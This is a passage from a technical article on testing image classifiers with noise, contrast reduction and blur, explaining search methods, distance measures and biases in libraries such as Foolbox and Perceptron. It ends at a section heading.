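# Testing image classifiers with noise, contrast reduction and blur: the search for the smallest corruption that changes a prediction

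## What is measured: the smallest corruption that changes a prediction

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". In a simple family of robustness tests, the tester takes an image that the classifier labels correctly, either adds random noise, lowers the contrast or blurs it, and increases the strength of that corruption until the label changes. The smallest strength that changes the label is the measure of the classifier's robustness on that image.

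Here, a corruption is a change made to an image without knowledge of the classifier. The tester sets its strength with a single number, ε, which is 0 for the original image. A flip is a change in the predicted class from the correct label to another one. A probe is a test that applies one kind of corruption at rising strength in search of a flip. The threshold is the smallest strength, or the smallest distance from the original image, at which the search found a flip. *Foolbox v0.8.0* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) described a free Python library from the University of Tübingen with five such probes: uniform noise, Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned white or black), contrast reduction and Gaussian blur.

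### Images as points, labels as regions

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in total. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images, has 784 values. Each value lies between 0 and 255 in most image files, or between 0 and 1 after rescaling.

Such a list is also a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per value. The bounds confine the permitted images to a box in that space. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) write the classifier as a function f from vectors of m pixel values to the labels 1 to k. The function divides the box into regions, one for each label, and the surface between regions is the decision boundary.

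Corrupting an image moves the point that represents it. Lowering the contrast moves the point in a straight line towards a uniform grey image, blurring moves it along a curve, and adding a noise pattern moves it in a random direction. The prediction flips when the point leaves the region of the correct label. The boundary of that region need not lie where people would draw it, so the predicted label can change while the object is still easy to see, or stay correct long after a person could no longer recognise the object.

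### How far the image has moved

There are several ways to measure the distance between an image and its corrupted copy, and which of two copies is closer can depend on the measure used. For example, suppose an image has three grey pixels with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). One corruption changes them to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), and another changes them to (0.5, 0.8, 0.6).

| Distance | How to compute it | (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.8, 0.6) |
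|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed values | 2 | 3 |
| L2 | square root of the summed squared changes | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| L∞ | largest change to any value | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mean squared | summed squared changes divided by the number of values | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The second copy is closer to the original under L∞, but the first is closer under the other three measures. A classifier can therefore appear more robust than another under one distance and less robust under a different one, even though its behaviour has not changed.

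Mean squared distance is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values, so both measures rank corrupted copies in the same order if the images are the same size. But only L2 distance grows with image size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on pixel values between 0 and 1, gives a mean squared distance of about 0.01 on an image of any size. Its L2 distance is about 2.8 on an MNIST digit and about 39 on a 224 × 224 colour image. L2 thresholds from datasets with different image sizes are therefore hard to compare without correcting for size. Doubling the noise doubles the L2 distance but quadruples the mean squared distance, so a classifier whose threshold is four times as high in mean squared distance tolerates twice as much noise.

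Rauber and colleagues divide every value by its permitted range before computing mean squared distance, so the result is the same whether an image is stored on a scale of 0 to 255 or 0 to 1.

### The definitions of ρ(x) and R

With a distance d chosen, Rauber and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier on one image x as the size of the smallest change that succeeds:

ρ(x) = the minimum of d(x, x + δ) over all changes δ for which x + δ is adversarial.

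"Adversarial" means that the changed image meets a criterion which the tester has picked. By default the criterion is misclassification, f(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. The tester may choose another, for instance that the correct label has dropped out of the five likeliest. Such a criterion is harder to meet and so gives larger distances. The robustness of the classifier as a whole is the average over many images:

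R = the mean of ρ(x) over the test images.

Rauber and colleagues credit the measure to Szegedy and colleagues, who searched for the smallest L2 change that makes a classifier give an image a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. For six small MNIST classifiers, Szegedy and colleagues reported average root-mean-square distances between 0.058 and 0.14. The classifier with the largest distance was also the least accurate, with a test error of 20%. The most accurate had a test error of 1.54% and a distance of 0.065. A poor classifier can therefore have a large R, so R should be reported with ordinary accuracy.

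If one search in a thousand finds no corruption that changes the prediction, the distance for that image should be recorded as infinite, which makes the mean infinite too. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) therefore used the median in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They recorded failed searches as infinite and images the classifier got wrong before any corruption as 0, so their median is the distance at which accuracy has fallen to 50%.

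Neither a mean nor a median describes the most fragile images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes this objection to average figures in general, arguing that a report that 90% of images withstand changes up to some size gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. One remedy is to publish the whole distribution. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plot the share of images still classified correctly against the size of the permitted change, and show that two classifiers' curves can cross. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 17 defended classifiers moved at least five places in an L2 ranking when they were compared at a size of change other than the customary one.

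### Every search gives an upper bound

Szegedy and colleagues called computing ρ(x) exactly for a neural network a hard problem and settled for an approximation. Rauber and colleagues consider finding the true minimum "close to impossible in any practical setting". *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that checking whether an image keeps its label under every possible change within a given L∞ distance is in general computationally intractable. A search can therefore only try some changes and keep the smallest one that changes the label. This proves that ρ(x) is no larger than the distance found, but an untried change might work at a tenth of that distance.

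A probe can overestimate ρ(x) for two reasons. It tries only one kind of change, such as blur, and the point where that change first flips the label may be farther away than the nearest point of the decision boundary. The search over strengths may also step past the first flip. This second error is usually small, and the tester can shrink it with finer steps. Finer steps don't reduce the first error, which can be large. On a plain MNIST network, Schott and colleagues found a median L2 distance of 5.2 with Gaussian noise alone and 1.1 when they kept the best result from all their L2 attacks.

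Stronger searches have the same problem, though less severely. Schott and colleagues re-examined a well-known defended network whose developers had reported a median L2 distance above 5. A different attack reduced the figure to 1.4, because the earlier search had missed most of the nearby flips. This is why Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible on each image and keeping the smallest distance that any of them finds. That minimum is suitable for estimating ρ(x), but it discards the information needed to tell how much blur a classifier tolerates.

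This one-sidedness has exceptions. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used formal verification, which proves properties of programs, to construct changed images that are provably the closest possible. They showed that one defence really did increase the required distance, by a factor of 4.2. Some classifiers also permit a lower bound. For one of their own models, Schott and colleagues derived a mean L2 distance of at least about 0.69, assuming that an internal optimisation had found its true minimum, while the best attacks reached a median of 2.3. Because one figure is a mean and the other a median, they do not strictly bracket a single quantity, but they give an idea of how large the gap can be between the smallest change a search finds and the proven lower bound.

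A threshold from a probe is therefore a fairly direct measure of how much of that corruption the classifier tolerates on the image, although the search and, with noise, chance also affect it. It is a much poorer estimate of ρ(x), because it is only an upper bound and often a high one.

### Why a blur counts as an attack

In Foolbox, an attack is any procedure that takes an image, its label, a classifier, a criterion and a distance, and returns a changed image that meets the criterion. Gaussian blur therefore counts as an attack, even though it doesn't target the weaknesses of a particular classifier. The term "adversarial" is similarly broad. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, note that the new label of an adversarial image need not be a mistake by human standards, because it "might make perfect sense to humans". An image blurred beyond recognition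 is adversarial in this sense if the classifier's label for it changes.

Brendel and colleagues sort attacks by the information they need. Gradient-based attacks use the network's derivatives, score-based attacks use its class probabilities, and transfer-based attacks use its training data to build a substitute model. Decision-based attacks need only the final label, and the five probes are of this kind. The 2017 report lists the probes under the broader heading of black-box attacks. Foolbox's later documentation page, *Decision-based attacks*, lists them with the Boundary Attack, a much stronger method that starts from a heavily altered image and moves it back towards the original.

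A probe needs only the network's predicted label, so flattened gradients don't affect it. Some defences flatten a network's gradients but leave it about as fragile as before, so gradient-based attacks fail and the network looks robust. Brendel and colleagues demonstrated this with defensive distillation, a training method with that side effect. On MNIST, a standard gradient attack failed outright against the distilled network, but the Boundary Attack, which also uses only the label, changed predictions at a mean squared distance of 0.0042, only slightly more than the 0.0036 it needed without the defence. A probe also works on a commercial service that returns only a label.

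The probes are weak as ordinary attacks. A noise probe that scales one fixed pattern is a line search along a random direction. Brendel and colleagues call this a "naive" attack and say its changes are orders of magnitude larger than those of the usual methods. The probes have other uses in an attack library. Schott and colleagues ran the Gaussian and salt-and-pepper versions as baselines, and Foolbox's Pointwise Attack, which resets altered pixels one at a time, starts by default from an image whose prediction the salt-and-pepper probe has already changed.

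### Foolbox from 2017 to 2026

All five probes were in the first public release, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, a compilation of the release notes. That release offered mean squared and mean absolute distance, and version 0.15.0 added L0 and L∞. Through version 2.3, each probe automatically increased its strength until the classifier made an error, so users could run it without choosing a strength.

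Foolbox version 3, a complete rewrite for speed described in a 2020 paper, changed this arrangement. It keeps an internal search for blur and salt-and-pepper noise. Contrast reduction comes in three variants, one with a fixed size and two that search. Additive uniform and Gaussian noise are available only at a fixed size, with either a single random draw or repeated draws. To get a Gaussian noise threshold, a user has to supply a series of sizes and pick the smallest one that caused a flip, so the precision of the result depends on the series. Version 2.3 raised the standard deviation of the noise, while version 3 fixes its L2 length. A "Gaussian noise result from Foolbox" can therefore be either quantity, and the two scales differ by a factor of nearly 400 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

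Foolbox is widely used but close to dormant. PyUp dates version 3.3.4 to 4 March 2024, and PyPI's *Foolbox* page still listed it as the current release in December 2026. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* entry for the project showed no commits in the previous year and 13,827 downloads in the previous month. SecML-Torch's *secmlt.adv.evasion.foolbox_attacks package* wraps one of Foolbox's gradient-based attacks.

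Because such changes alter the results, Rauber and colleagues ask everyone who publishes a Foolbox result to state the version, input images, attacks, any non-default settings, criterion and distance. They increase the second part of the three-part version number when a change can affect benchmark results, and the third for fixes that do not, so two results should be comparable if the first two parts of their version numbers match.

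That rule is slightly too lax for the probes. Version 0.9.5 fixed the contrast probe for classifiers whose lowest permitted pixel value is not zero, and version 3.3.1 made what its release note calls a "serious bug fix" to the salt-and-pepper probe. Both fixes raised only the last part of the version number. The rule would therefore treat salt-and-pepper thresholds from versions 3.3.0 and 3.3.1 as comparable, which it probably should not, so it is safer to give the full version number.

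## How the line search finds a flip, and what biases it

Because strength is a probe's only setting, the tester just has to find where along one path the label first changes. The procedure is the same for all five corruptions:

1. Classify the original image. If its label is already wrong, record a threshold of 0 and stop.
2. Choose a path x(ε), which is a rule that turns each strength into a corrupted image, with x(0) equal to the original.
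3. Choose a grid of rising strengths ε₁, ε₂, …, εₙ. The last one is the upper limit of the search.
4. Build x(ε₁), cut any pixel values outside the permitted range back to it, and ask the classifier for a label.
5. If the label is wrong, stop and return ε₁, or the distance between x(ε₁) and the original. If the label is correct, repeat step 4 with the next strength.
6. If the label is still correct at εₙ, record the search as failed.

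The *contrast reduction* module in Baidu's Perceptron robustness library, for example, searches along the path x(ε) = (1 − ε)x + εg, where g is a uniform grey image halfway between the darkest and lightest permitted values. Its grid of ε values is evenly spaced up to a limit that the user sets.

### Linear and binary search

Trying the strengths in order, as above, is a linear search. A binary search starts with two strengths, a lower one at which the classifier gives the correct label and a higher one at which it gives a wrong label. It tests the strength midway between them, replaces the higher strength with this midpoint if the label is wrong or the lower strength if the label is correct, and repeats.

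Foolbox 3 offers both a linear and a binary search for contrast reduction. By default, the linear search tries up to 1,000 strengths and locates the flip to within 1/1,000 of the full range. The binary search halves the range 15 times, using 15 queries, and locates the flip to within 1/32,768 of the range, which is about 33 times as precise. On 10,000 images, the linear search can need 10 million queries, while the binary search needs 150,000. This difference matters if the classifier is a paid online service.

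Most of the other probes nevertheless use linear search. Foolbox 3 tries 1,000 strengths each for blur and salt-and-pepper noise. Foolbox 2.3 tried 1,000 each for uniform noise, Gaussian noise, contrast and blur, and 100 for salt-and-pepper noise, with ten repetitions.

Linear search is slower but makes a weaker assumption. A binary search finds the first flip only if the label changes once along the path and then stays wrong. If the label changes, returns and changes again, the search can end at the later flip. Suppose that lowering the contrast of a cat picture produces these labels:

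| Strength ε | 0 to 0.312 | 0.312 to 0.338 | 0.338 to 0.700 | 0.700 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | cat | fox | cat | fox |

The first flip is at 0.312. The result of a search depends on where it looks:

| Search | Queries | Reported threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, steps of 0.1 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Linear, steps of 0.05 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Linear, steps of 0.02 | 16 | 0.32 |
| Linear, steps of 0.001 | 312 | 0.312 |
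| Binary, 15 halvings | 15 | 0.70001 |
| Linear in steps of 0.02, then 10 halvings | 26 | 0.31201 |

The binary search first tests 0.5, gets "cat" and discards everything below 0.5. It then converges with great precision on 0.7, which is more than twice the true threshold. The two coarsest linear searches give the same wrong answer for a different reason. With steps of 0.05, the search tests 0.30 and 0.35 and misses the stretch of "fox" between them. A grid can miss a stretch of wrong labels only if the stretch is narrower than the grid's step. The stretch here is 0.026 wide, and in a random position it would have about an even chance of falling between two steps of 0.05.

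The last row combines the two methods. A linear search finds a short interval containing a flip, and binary search then narrows it. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) uses this combination to measure the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction. *Sign-OPT* (2019), which builds on that attack, notes that binary search alone works only in a small local region. For contrast and blur, the combination seems the best default, since it takes little more computation than binary search and misses flips only when its coarse grid steps over them.

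The faster a classifier's scores can change, the finer the grid must be. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, choose their step from the network's Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much its output can change per unit of distance. If no class score can change by more than L per unit, and the correct class leads the next by m, then the prediction cannot flip within a distance of m/2L. For a large network, the provable bound on L is usually so loose that the steps would be impractically small. Formal verification can sometimes rule out flips over a whole range of strengths, but otherwise a linear search can miss flips between its grid points.

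### How often the correct label returns

If correct labels hardly ever returned, none of this would matter much. Direct measurements are scarce. The most useful come from Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*. They followed medical images through 13 rising strengths of noise or blur, with an all-black image as a fourteenth step. The model was MedGemma, which takes an image and a question and here chose its answer from a short list that included "I don't know". All the images were ones that it had first answered correctly and confidently. Leaving out the black image, these are the numbers for which the correct answer was lost and later came back:

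| Images | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs (APTOS) | 0 of 256 | 43 of 256 (17%) |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 50 of 346 (14%) | 29 of 346 (8%) |
| Radiology, yes/no questions (VQA-RAD) | 2 of 128 (2%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |

Overall, that is about one path in ten. Hao and Floresca also count an answer as lost when the model abstains or gives the correct answer a probability below one half, so not every case is a flip in the sense used here.

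When a model returns to the correct label under heavier corruption, it may not have recognised the picture again. On the blurred retina photographs, the model answered none of the 256 correctly at strength 10, so all 43 recoveries came under even heavier blur. All the skin-lesion recoveries belonged to a single class, and by the last strength the model was giving nearly the same answer to every image. It had apparently fallen back on a default answer that happened to be right for some of them. A binary search goes wrong whether or not the model has recognised the picture, because the search uses only the label.

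A binary search that first checks the fully black image can miss flips at weaker corruption strengths. MedGemma labelled all 346 blacked-out skin images as actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition, which was the correct label for 64 of them. It had mislabelled all 64 at some weaker strength, so a linear search would have found a flip in each. The binary search would have found the correct label on the black image and recorded those 64 searches, 18.5% of the total, as failures.

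Contrast reduction has the same weakness, because at full strength it turns every picture into the same grey rectangle, and a classifier gives that rectangle one label. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a tenth of the images have that label and would still count as correct at full strength. Noise has a similar problem. According to a comment in Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.blended_noise* (2019), classifiers tend to put random noise images into the same class, so a search may need very many draws if the original image belongs to that class.

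Two studies of straight lines between photographs give indirect evidence on whether milder corruption can also change the label. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a small network to tell ships from planes and drew a line between every pair of correctly classified ships in the test set. On 11% of the lines, the prediction changed to "plane" and then back to "ship". Lines between most pairs of images in the dataset crossed the decision boundary at most once, and repeated crossings were more common among test images than among training images. For larger networks, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that a straight line between two images with the same label almost always keeps that label, but one illustrated line passes through four other regions. These lines blend two photographs, so the rates may not apply to noise or blur.

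Corruption can also correct a wrong answer. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) counted changes in both directions for models that read images and text. On MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, corruption turned 1.1–1.8% of answers from wrong to right. Changes from right to wrong rose from 1.8% at low severity to 6.3% at high, so the two rates were not far apart at low severity. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that stronger corruption pushed more originally wrong answers towards the right one, and sensibly treats this as instability rather than robustness.

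A first-flip threshold does not reflect this instability. On the cat picture, a linear search with steps of 0.02 returns 0.32, and it would return the same figure if the label stayed "fox" from there on. The flip probability in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) captures the instability by measuring how often the prediction changes from one frame of an image sequence to the next. With frames 0.02 apart, the cat's label changes in 3 of 50 transitions, compared with 1 of 50 if it had flipped only once. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) explains that successive noise frames are unrelated, so for noise each frame is compared with the first one instead.

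### A fresh draw at every step lowers the threshold

Noise adds a bias to the search that contrast reduction and blur do not. At each strength, the tester can either scale up the same random pattern (a fixed draw) or sample a new one (a fresh draw). Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.additive_noise* (2019) takes a fresh draw at each of up to 10,000 strengths and by default stops at the first flip. Each extra strength tested is another chance for a random pattern to change the label, so a finer grid lowers the measured threshold even though the classifier is the same.

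A simple model with a flat decision boundary at L2 distance r from the image and no clipping shows how large the effect is. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary affects the label. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value, this component is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so one draw flips the label with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability is 2.3% at σ = 0.5r and 16% at σ = r.

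Now let the search try σ = h, 2h, 3h and so on, with a fresh draw each time. The draws are independent, so the probability that the label has survived K steps is

[1 − Φ(−r/h)] × [1 − Φ(−r/2h)] × … × [1 − Φ(−r/Kh)].

The median threshold is the first strength at which this product is no greater than one half. With a step of 0.01r, the product is 0.523 after 62 steps and 0.493 after 63, so the median is 0.63r. Finer steps give lower values:

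| Step | Median threshold | Draws up to that point | Chance that one draw at that strength flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01r | 0.63r | 63 | 5.6% |
| 0.001r | 0.45r | about 450 | 1.3% |
| 0.0001r | 0.35r | about 3,500 | 0.2% |

With fresh draws, making the grid a hundred times finer therefore nearly halves the measured threshold, and further refinement keeps lowering it toward zero, though ever more slowly. With a fixed draw or a deterministic corruption, finer steps lower the threshold by less than one old step, unless they reveal a range of wrong labels that the old grid missed.

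The bias also distorts comparisons between classifiers tested on the same grid. With a step of 0.001, a classifier whose boundary lies at r = 0.1 has a median threshold of 0.063, and one whose boundary lies at r = 1 has a median threshold of 0.45. The second boundary is ten times as far away, but the second threshold is only about seven times as high. This is because the step is 0.01r for the first classifier and 0.001r for the second, so the second search makes many more draws before the noise reaches the same fraction of r.

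Chance also makes the results for a single image vary between runs. With a step of 0.001r, half of all runs end between about 0.40r and 0.49r. Averaging over images reduces this spread but does not remove the downward bias. Hao and Floresca repeated their noise tests with four random seeds (starting values for the random number generator). On each of the three datasets, the whole group of images broke down at the same noise strength with every seed. This suggests that the seed has little effect, but the grid of 13 noise strengths was too coarse to reveal small differences, and all four runs used the same grid.

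Binary search with fresh draws is even worse, and it errs in the opposite direction. Huawei (2019) uses it in the salt-and-pepper attack of its MindArmour library, with ten halvings, new noise at each, and up to 100 restarts if it finds no flip. Each halving treats the result of one random draw as if it held for every draw at that strength. In the flat-boundary model with Gaussian noise, suppose the search covers strengths from 0 to 4r. It begins at 2r, where a single draw flips the label with probability 31%. In the 69% of runs where the first draw doesn't flip the label, the search discards everything below 2r. Any flip it then finds is above 2r, more than three times the 0.63r of the linear search with steps of 0.01r. Binary search should therefore use a fixed draw.

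### More fixed patterns also lower the threshold

With a fixed draw, the random pattern sets a direction, and raising σ moves the image along it. In this model, the unscaled pattern's component towards the boundary, z, follows a standard normal distribution. If z is positive, the label flips at σ = r/z, where r is the image's distance from the boundary. If z is negative, as it is for half of all draws, the image moves away from the boundary and the label never flips.

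Testers avoid most of these failures by trying several patterns and keeping the smallest threshold. The smallest threshold belongs to the largest z. For n patterns, the median m of the largest z satisfies Φ(m)ⁿ = 1/2, and the median of the smallest threshold is r/m:

| Fixed patterns | Φ(m) | m | Median of the smallest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | none, because half of the patterns never flip the label |
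| 10 | 0.9330 | 1.50 | 0.67r |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 2.46 | 0.41r |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20 | 0.31r |

The number of patterns now has the same effect as the number of steps did with fresh draws. The same table also covers repeated draws at one strength. Foolbox 3 has noise attacks that sample up to 100 patterns of a given size and succeed if any of them flips the label. The chance of at least one flip in 100 draws reaches one half when Φ(r/σ)¹⁰⁰ = 1/2, which again gives σ ≈ 0.41r. The Foolbox 3 value differs slightly because the attacks fix the length of the noise pattern, not its standard deviation. If a user then runs the repeated attack over a fine series of sizes and keeps the smallest success, the extra steps lower the result further.

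Baidu's blended-noise search draws up to 1,000 images of pure noise, keeps the first one that the classifier doesn't give the photograph's correct label, and fades the photograph into it in up to 10,000 steps. The end of the path is then certain to be misclassified, which removes the main cause of failure. Because the search keeps the first such image rather than the most damaging of many, allowing more draws mostly helps when the search would otherwise fail.

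The remedy for both kinds of draw is to report a quantity whose value doesn't depend on how much computation the tester uses, so that more computation only makes the estimate more precise. One such quantity is the strength at which 10% of random patterns flip the label. In the flat-boundary model this strength is 0.78r, whether the tester uses 100 patterns or 100,000. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) does something similar for a whole test set. It fits an S-shaped curve to accuracy at rising strengths and takes the curve's midpoint as the threshold. Both methods need more queries than stopping at the first flip.

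### Failed searches and the choice of average

The usual convention is that of Schott and colleagues: 0 for images misclassified from the start, infinity for failed searches, and the median of them all. Rauber and colleagues, who use a mean, do not state what to do with failures, so testers have had to decide for themselves. The choice can matter more than anything in the search. Suppose that ten images give these thresholds:

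0, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, failed, failed.

The median is 0.135. The mean is infinite under the usual convention, 0.125 if the tester drops the failures, and 0.30 if the tester counts each failure as 1, the upper limit. Dropping them is the worst option, because a better classifier can then get a lower score. If the image that used to flip at 0.30 no longer flips, the mean of the remaining seven falls to 0.10, but the median of all ten stays at 0.135.

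Published summaries do not always make clear which convention they follow. For radiology images under noise, Hao and Floresca report a median breaking strength of 9 and an upper quartile of 10, with 37 of the 128 images never breaking. Those 37 are more than a quarter of the images, so the upper quartile could not be 10 if they were included. Readers can notice this because Hao and Floresca give the number of unbroken images.

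An infinite distance can also overstate a classifier's robustness. All 37 of those images kept their correct answer even when the picture was entirely black, and for 34 of them that answer was "No", so the model evidently didn't need the picture. Checking the label of a blank or fully corrupted image takes one query and identifies the default class. The tester can then count how many of the failed searches belong to that class.

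A search may also fail only because the grid stops too low. In Baidu's *gaussian blur* module, ε = 1 means a blur as wide as the image's longer side, but the default grid stops at ε = 0.2, or about 45 pixels on a 224-pixel image. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found that covering too little of the range of visible change can bias robustness estimates. The median is unaffected as long as it lies below the grid's upper limit. The mean depends on the limit if the tester counts each failed search as a flip at that limit. Scores based on the area under an accuracy curve also depend on the limit, as *Psychophysical Evaluation* notes for blur.

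### What a report should disclose

The list that Rauber and colleagues ask for, from the version number to the distance measure, covers only part of this. It includes only the settings that differ from the defaults, so a reader has to look up a default grid in the documentation for the version used. It omits the random seed and the number of queries.

A report should give the grid of strengths in physical units, such as the standard deviation of the noise as a share of the pixel range, because the meaning of ε depends on the code. In Baidu's additive-noise module, the function that draws the noise scales it by ε, and the search then multiplies it by ε again. Gaussian noise at ε = 0.1 therefore has a standard deviation of 0.0058 of the pixel range before clipping, rather than the 0.058 that scaling once would give, and evenly spaced values of ε produce unevenly spaced noise levels. The report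 should also give the lowest and highest strengths and the spacing, and state whether the search was linear, binary or a combination.

A report of a noise test should also state whether the draws were fixed or fresh, how many patterns the tester tried on each image, and whether the result is the smallest threshold, the median or another quantile. It should describe any rule that changes the grid between repeats. For example, Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.salt_pepper* (2019) can limit later repeats to 1.2 times the strength of the last flip. Reporting the seed lets others reproduce a run, but measuring how much the result varies requires several seeds. The maximum number of queries and the number actually used give a rough idea of how many chances the search had to find a noise pattern that happens to flip the prediction.

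Finally, the report should give how many images were misclassified before any corruption and how many searches failed, and the value entered for each. An adequate entry for a noise probe might read: "We added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to 1 of the pixel range, in 1,000 equal steps. The search was linear, used a fresh draw at each step and stopped at the first flip. We ran it five times per image, with seeds 0 to 4, and took the median. Of 1,000 images, 62 were misclassified at the start (entered as 0) and 18 never flipped (entered as infinity). Each image took at most 5,000 noisy queries, and 1,140 on average."

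## Uniform, Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise

Three of the five probes add random noise. Uniform and Gaussian noise change nearly every value in the image, most of them slightly, while salt-and-pepper noise changes only some pixels. Rauber and colleagues describe all three as i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) noise.

"Identically distributed" means that the noise on every value has the same probability distribution, whether the value belongs to the object, the background or a shadow. "Independent" means that the noise on one pixel gives no information about the noise on its neighbours. In uniform and Gaussian noise, the noise on a pixel's three colours is also independent, so it looks like fine coloured grain. Noise from a real camera often meets neither condition.

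Independent noise partly cancels when software averages neighbouring pixels. The average of k noise values has a standard deviation of σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of each. Suppose a tester adds noise with σ = 0.1 to a photograph of 896 × 896 pixels, and the software then shrinks it to 224 × 224 by averaging blocks of 4 × 4. The noise that reaches the classifier has a standard deviation of 0.025. If the tester adds the noise after shrinking the photograph, the standard deviation stays at 0.1. A noise threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says whether the noise was added before or after shrinking.

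The size of the noise is quite predictable, even though each value is random. The L2 length of a Gaussian pattern with n values and standard deviation σ is close to σ√n, with a typical relative deviation of 1/√(2n). This deviation is 2.5% for an MNIST digit and 0.2% for a 224 × 224 colour image. So fixing the length of the noise, as Foolbox 3 does, is nearly the same test as fixing its standard deviation, once the units are converted.

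### The formulas for uniform and Gaussian noise

With xᵢ for one value of the original image and x′ᵢ for the same value after the corruption, the formulas are:

- Uniform: x′ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + uᵢ), where uᵢ is equally likely to lie anywhere in [−w, w].
- Gaussian: x′ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + zᵢ), where zᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Here "clip" cuts a value back to the permitted range, and w is the half-width of the uniform noise.

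A fair comparison between the two needs noise of the same average size. The mean of the uniform noise is zero, so its variance is the average of u² over the interval:

(1/2w) × ∫ u² du from −w to w = (1/2w) × (2w³/3) = w²/3.

Uniform noise with half-width w has a standard deviation of w/√3, or about 0.58w. With a half-width of 0.3, it therefore has the same standard deviation as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.173, and before clipping both have the same expected mean squared distance from the original image.

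Uniform noise never changes a value by more than w, which is 1.73σ. Gaussian noise with the same σ exceeds that limit on about 8% of values, and its largest change in a 224 × 224 colour image is typically about 4.6σ. The Gaussian copy is therefore about 2.6 times as far from the original as the uniform copy in L∞ distance, although their L2 distances are nearly equal. This difference alone can make a classifier seem far more tolerant of Gaussian noise than of uniform noise when a tester reports L∞ thresholds.

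Uniform and Gaussian noise should usually flip a prediction at about the same σ. In the flat-boundary model, whether the label flips depends on a weighted sum of the noise on all the pixel values. If many pixels contribute to this sum, it is close to normally distributed for either kind of noise. A difference should appear only if the prediction depends on a handful of pixels, because Gaussian noise, unlike uniform noise, can occasionally change one of them by 3σ or more.

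### In Baidu's code the noise grows with the square of ε

The additive-noise module in Baidu's Perceptron library, which follows the design of Foolbox, uses the same matching rule. For an image whose values span a range R (255 or 1), it does the following at each strength ε:

1. For uniform noise, set w = εR and draw every noise value from [−w, w]. For Gaussian noise, draw from a normal distribution with σ = εR/√3.
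2. Multiply the whole pattern by ε, add it to the image and clip the result.

The factor R lets a given ε stand for the same share of the range on either pixel scale, which is also the reason that Foolbox gives for a similar factor in its gradient-based attacks. Because both steps scale the noise by ε, its actual half-width is ε²R instead of εR:

| ε | Half-width if scaled once | Actual half-width | Actual half-width in grey levels (0–255) | Actual σ of Gaussian noise |
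|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% of range | 1% | 2.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 23 | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 64 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 49% | 125 | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 255 | 58% |

With uniform noise, the first 442 of the 10,000 default strengths change no pixel by more than half a grey level, so saving the image with 256 whole-number levels would erase the noise. A step from one strength to the next widens the noise ten times as much near ε = 1 as near ε = 0.1.

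This is hard to guess from the module's documentation, which describes the strengths as standard deviations "of the Gaussian blur", presumably text left over from the blur module. Other libraries use the chosen strength directly as the standard deviation. Torchattacks, a collection of attacks for PyTorch, multiplies standard normal noise once by a chosen standard deviation, 0.1 by default, and clips the result. At that default, the noise is about 17 times as strong as Perceptron's at ε = 0.1, and matching it in Perceptron requires ε ≈ 0.42.

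The quirk doesn't change which of two classifiers ranks higher on a single image, since a larger ε still means more noise, but it can change which ranks higher on average over several images. Suppose classifier A flips at ε = 0.1 on one image and 0.7 on another, while classifier B flips at 0.45 on both. B has the higher mean ε, 0.45 against 0.40. The actual half-widths are 1% and 49% for A and about 20% for B, so A has the higher mean half-width, 25% against 20%.

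A reported distance avoids the problem of units. The software computes it by comparing the original image with the corrupted copy, value by value, after all scaling and clipping, so it is correct for the noise actually added, whatever number the search used to produce that noise. Readers can convert an ε only if they know which code produced it. The distance still depends on the code in one way, though. By the time the half-width reaches 1% of the range, Perceptron has tried 1,000 fresh patterns instead of 100, and the extra draws lower the expected threshold somewhat.

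The similarity between the two libraries does not establish that early Foolbox versions also scaled the noise twice. Their documentation describes ε only as a noise level between 0 and 1, which fits either formula. The source code of the exact version is worth checking before comparing an old Foolbox ε with any other figure.

### Clipping weakens the noise and lowers the contrast

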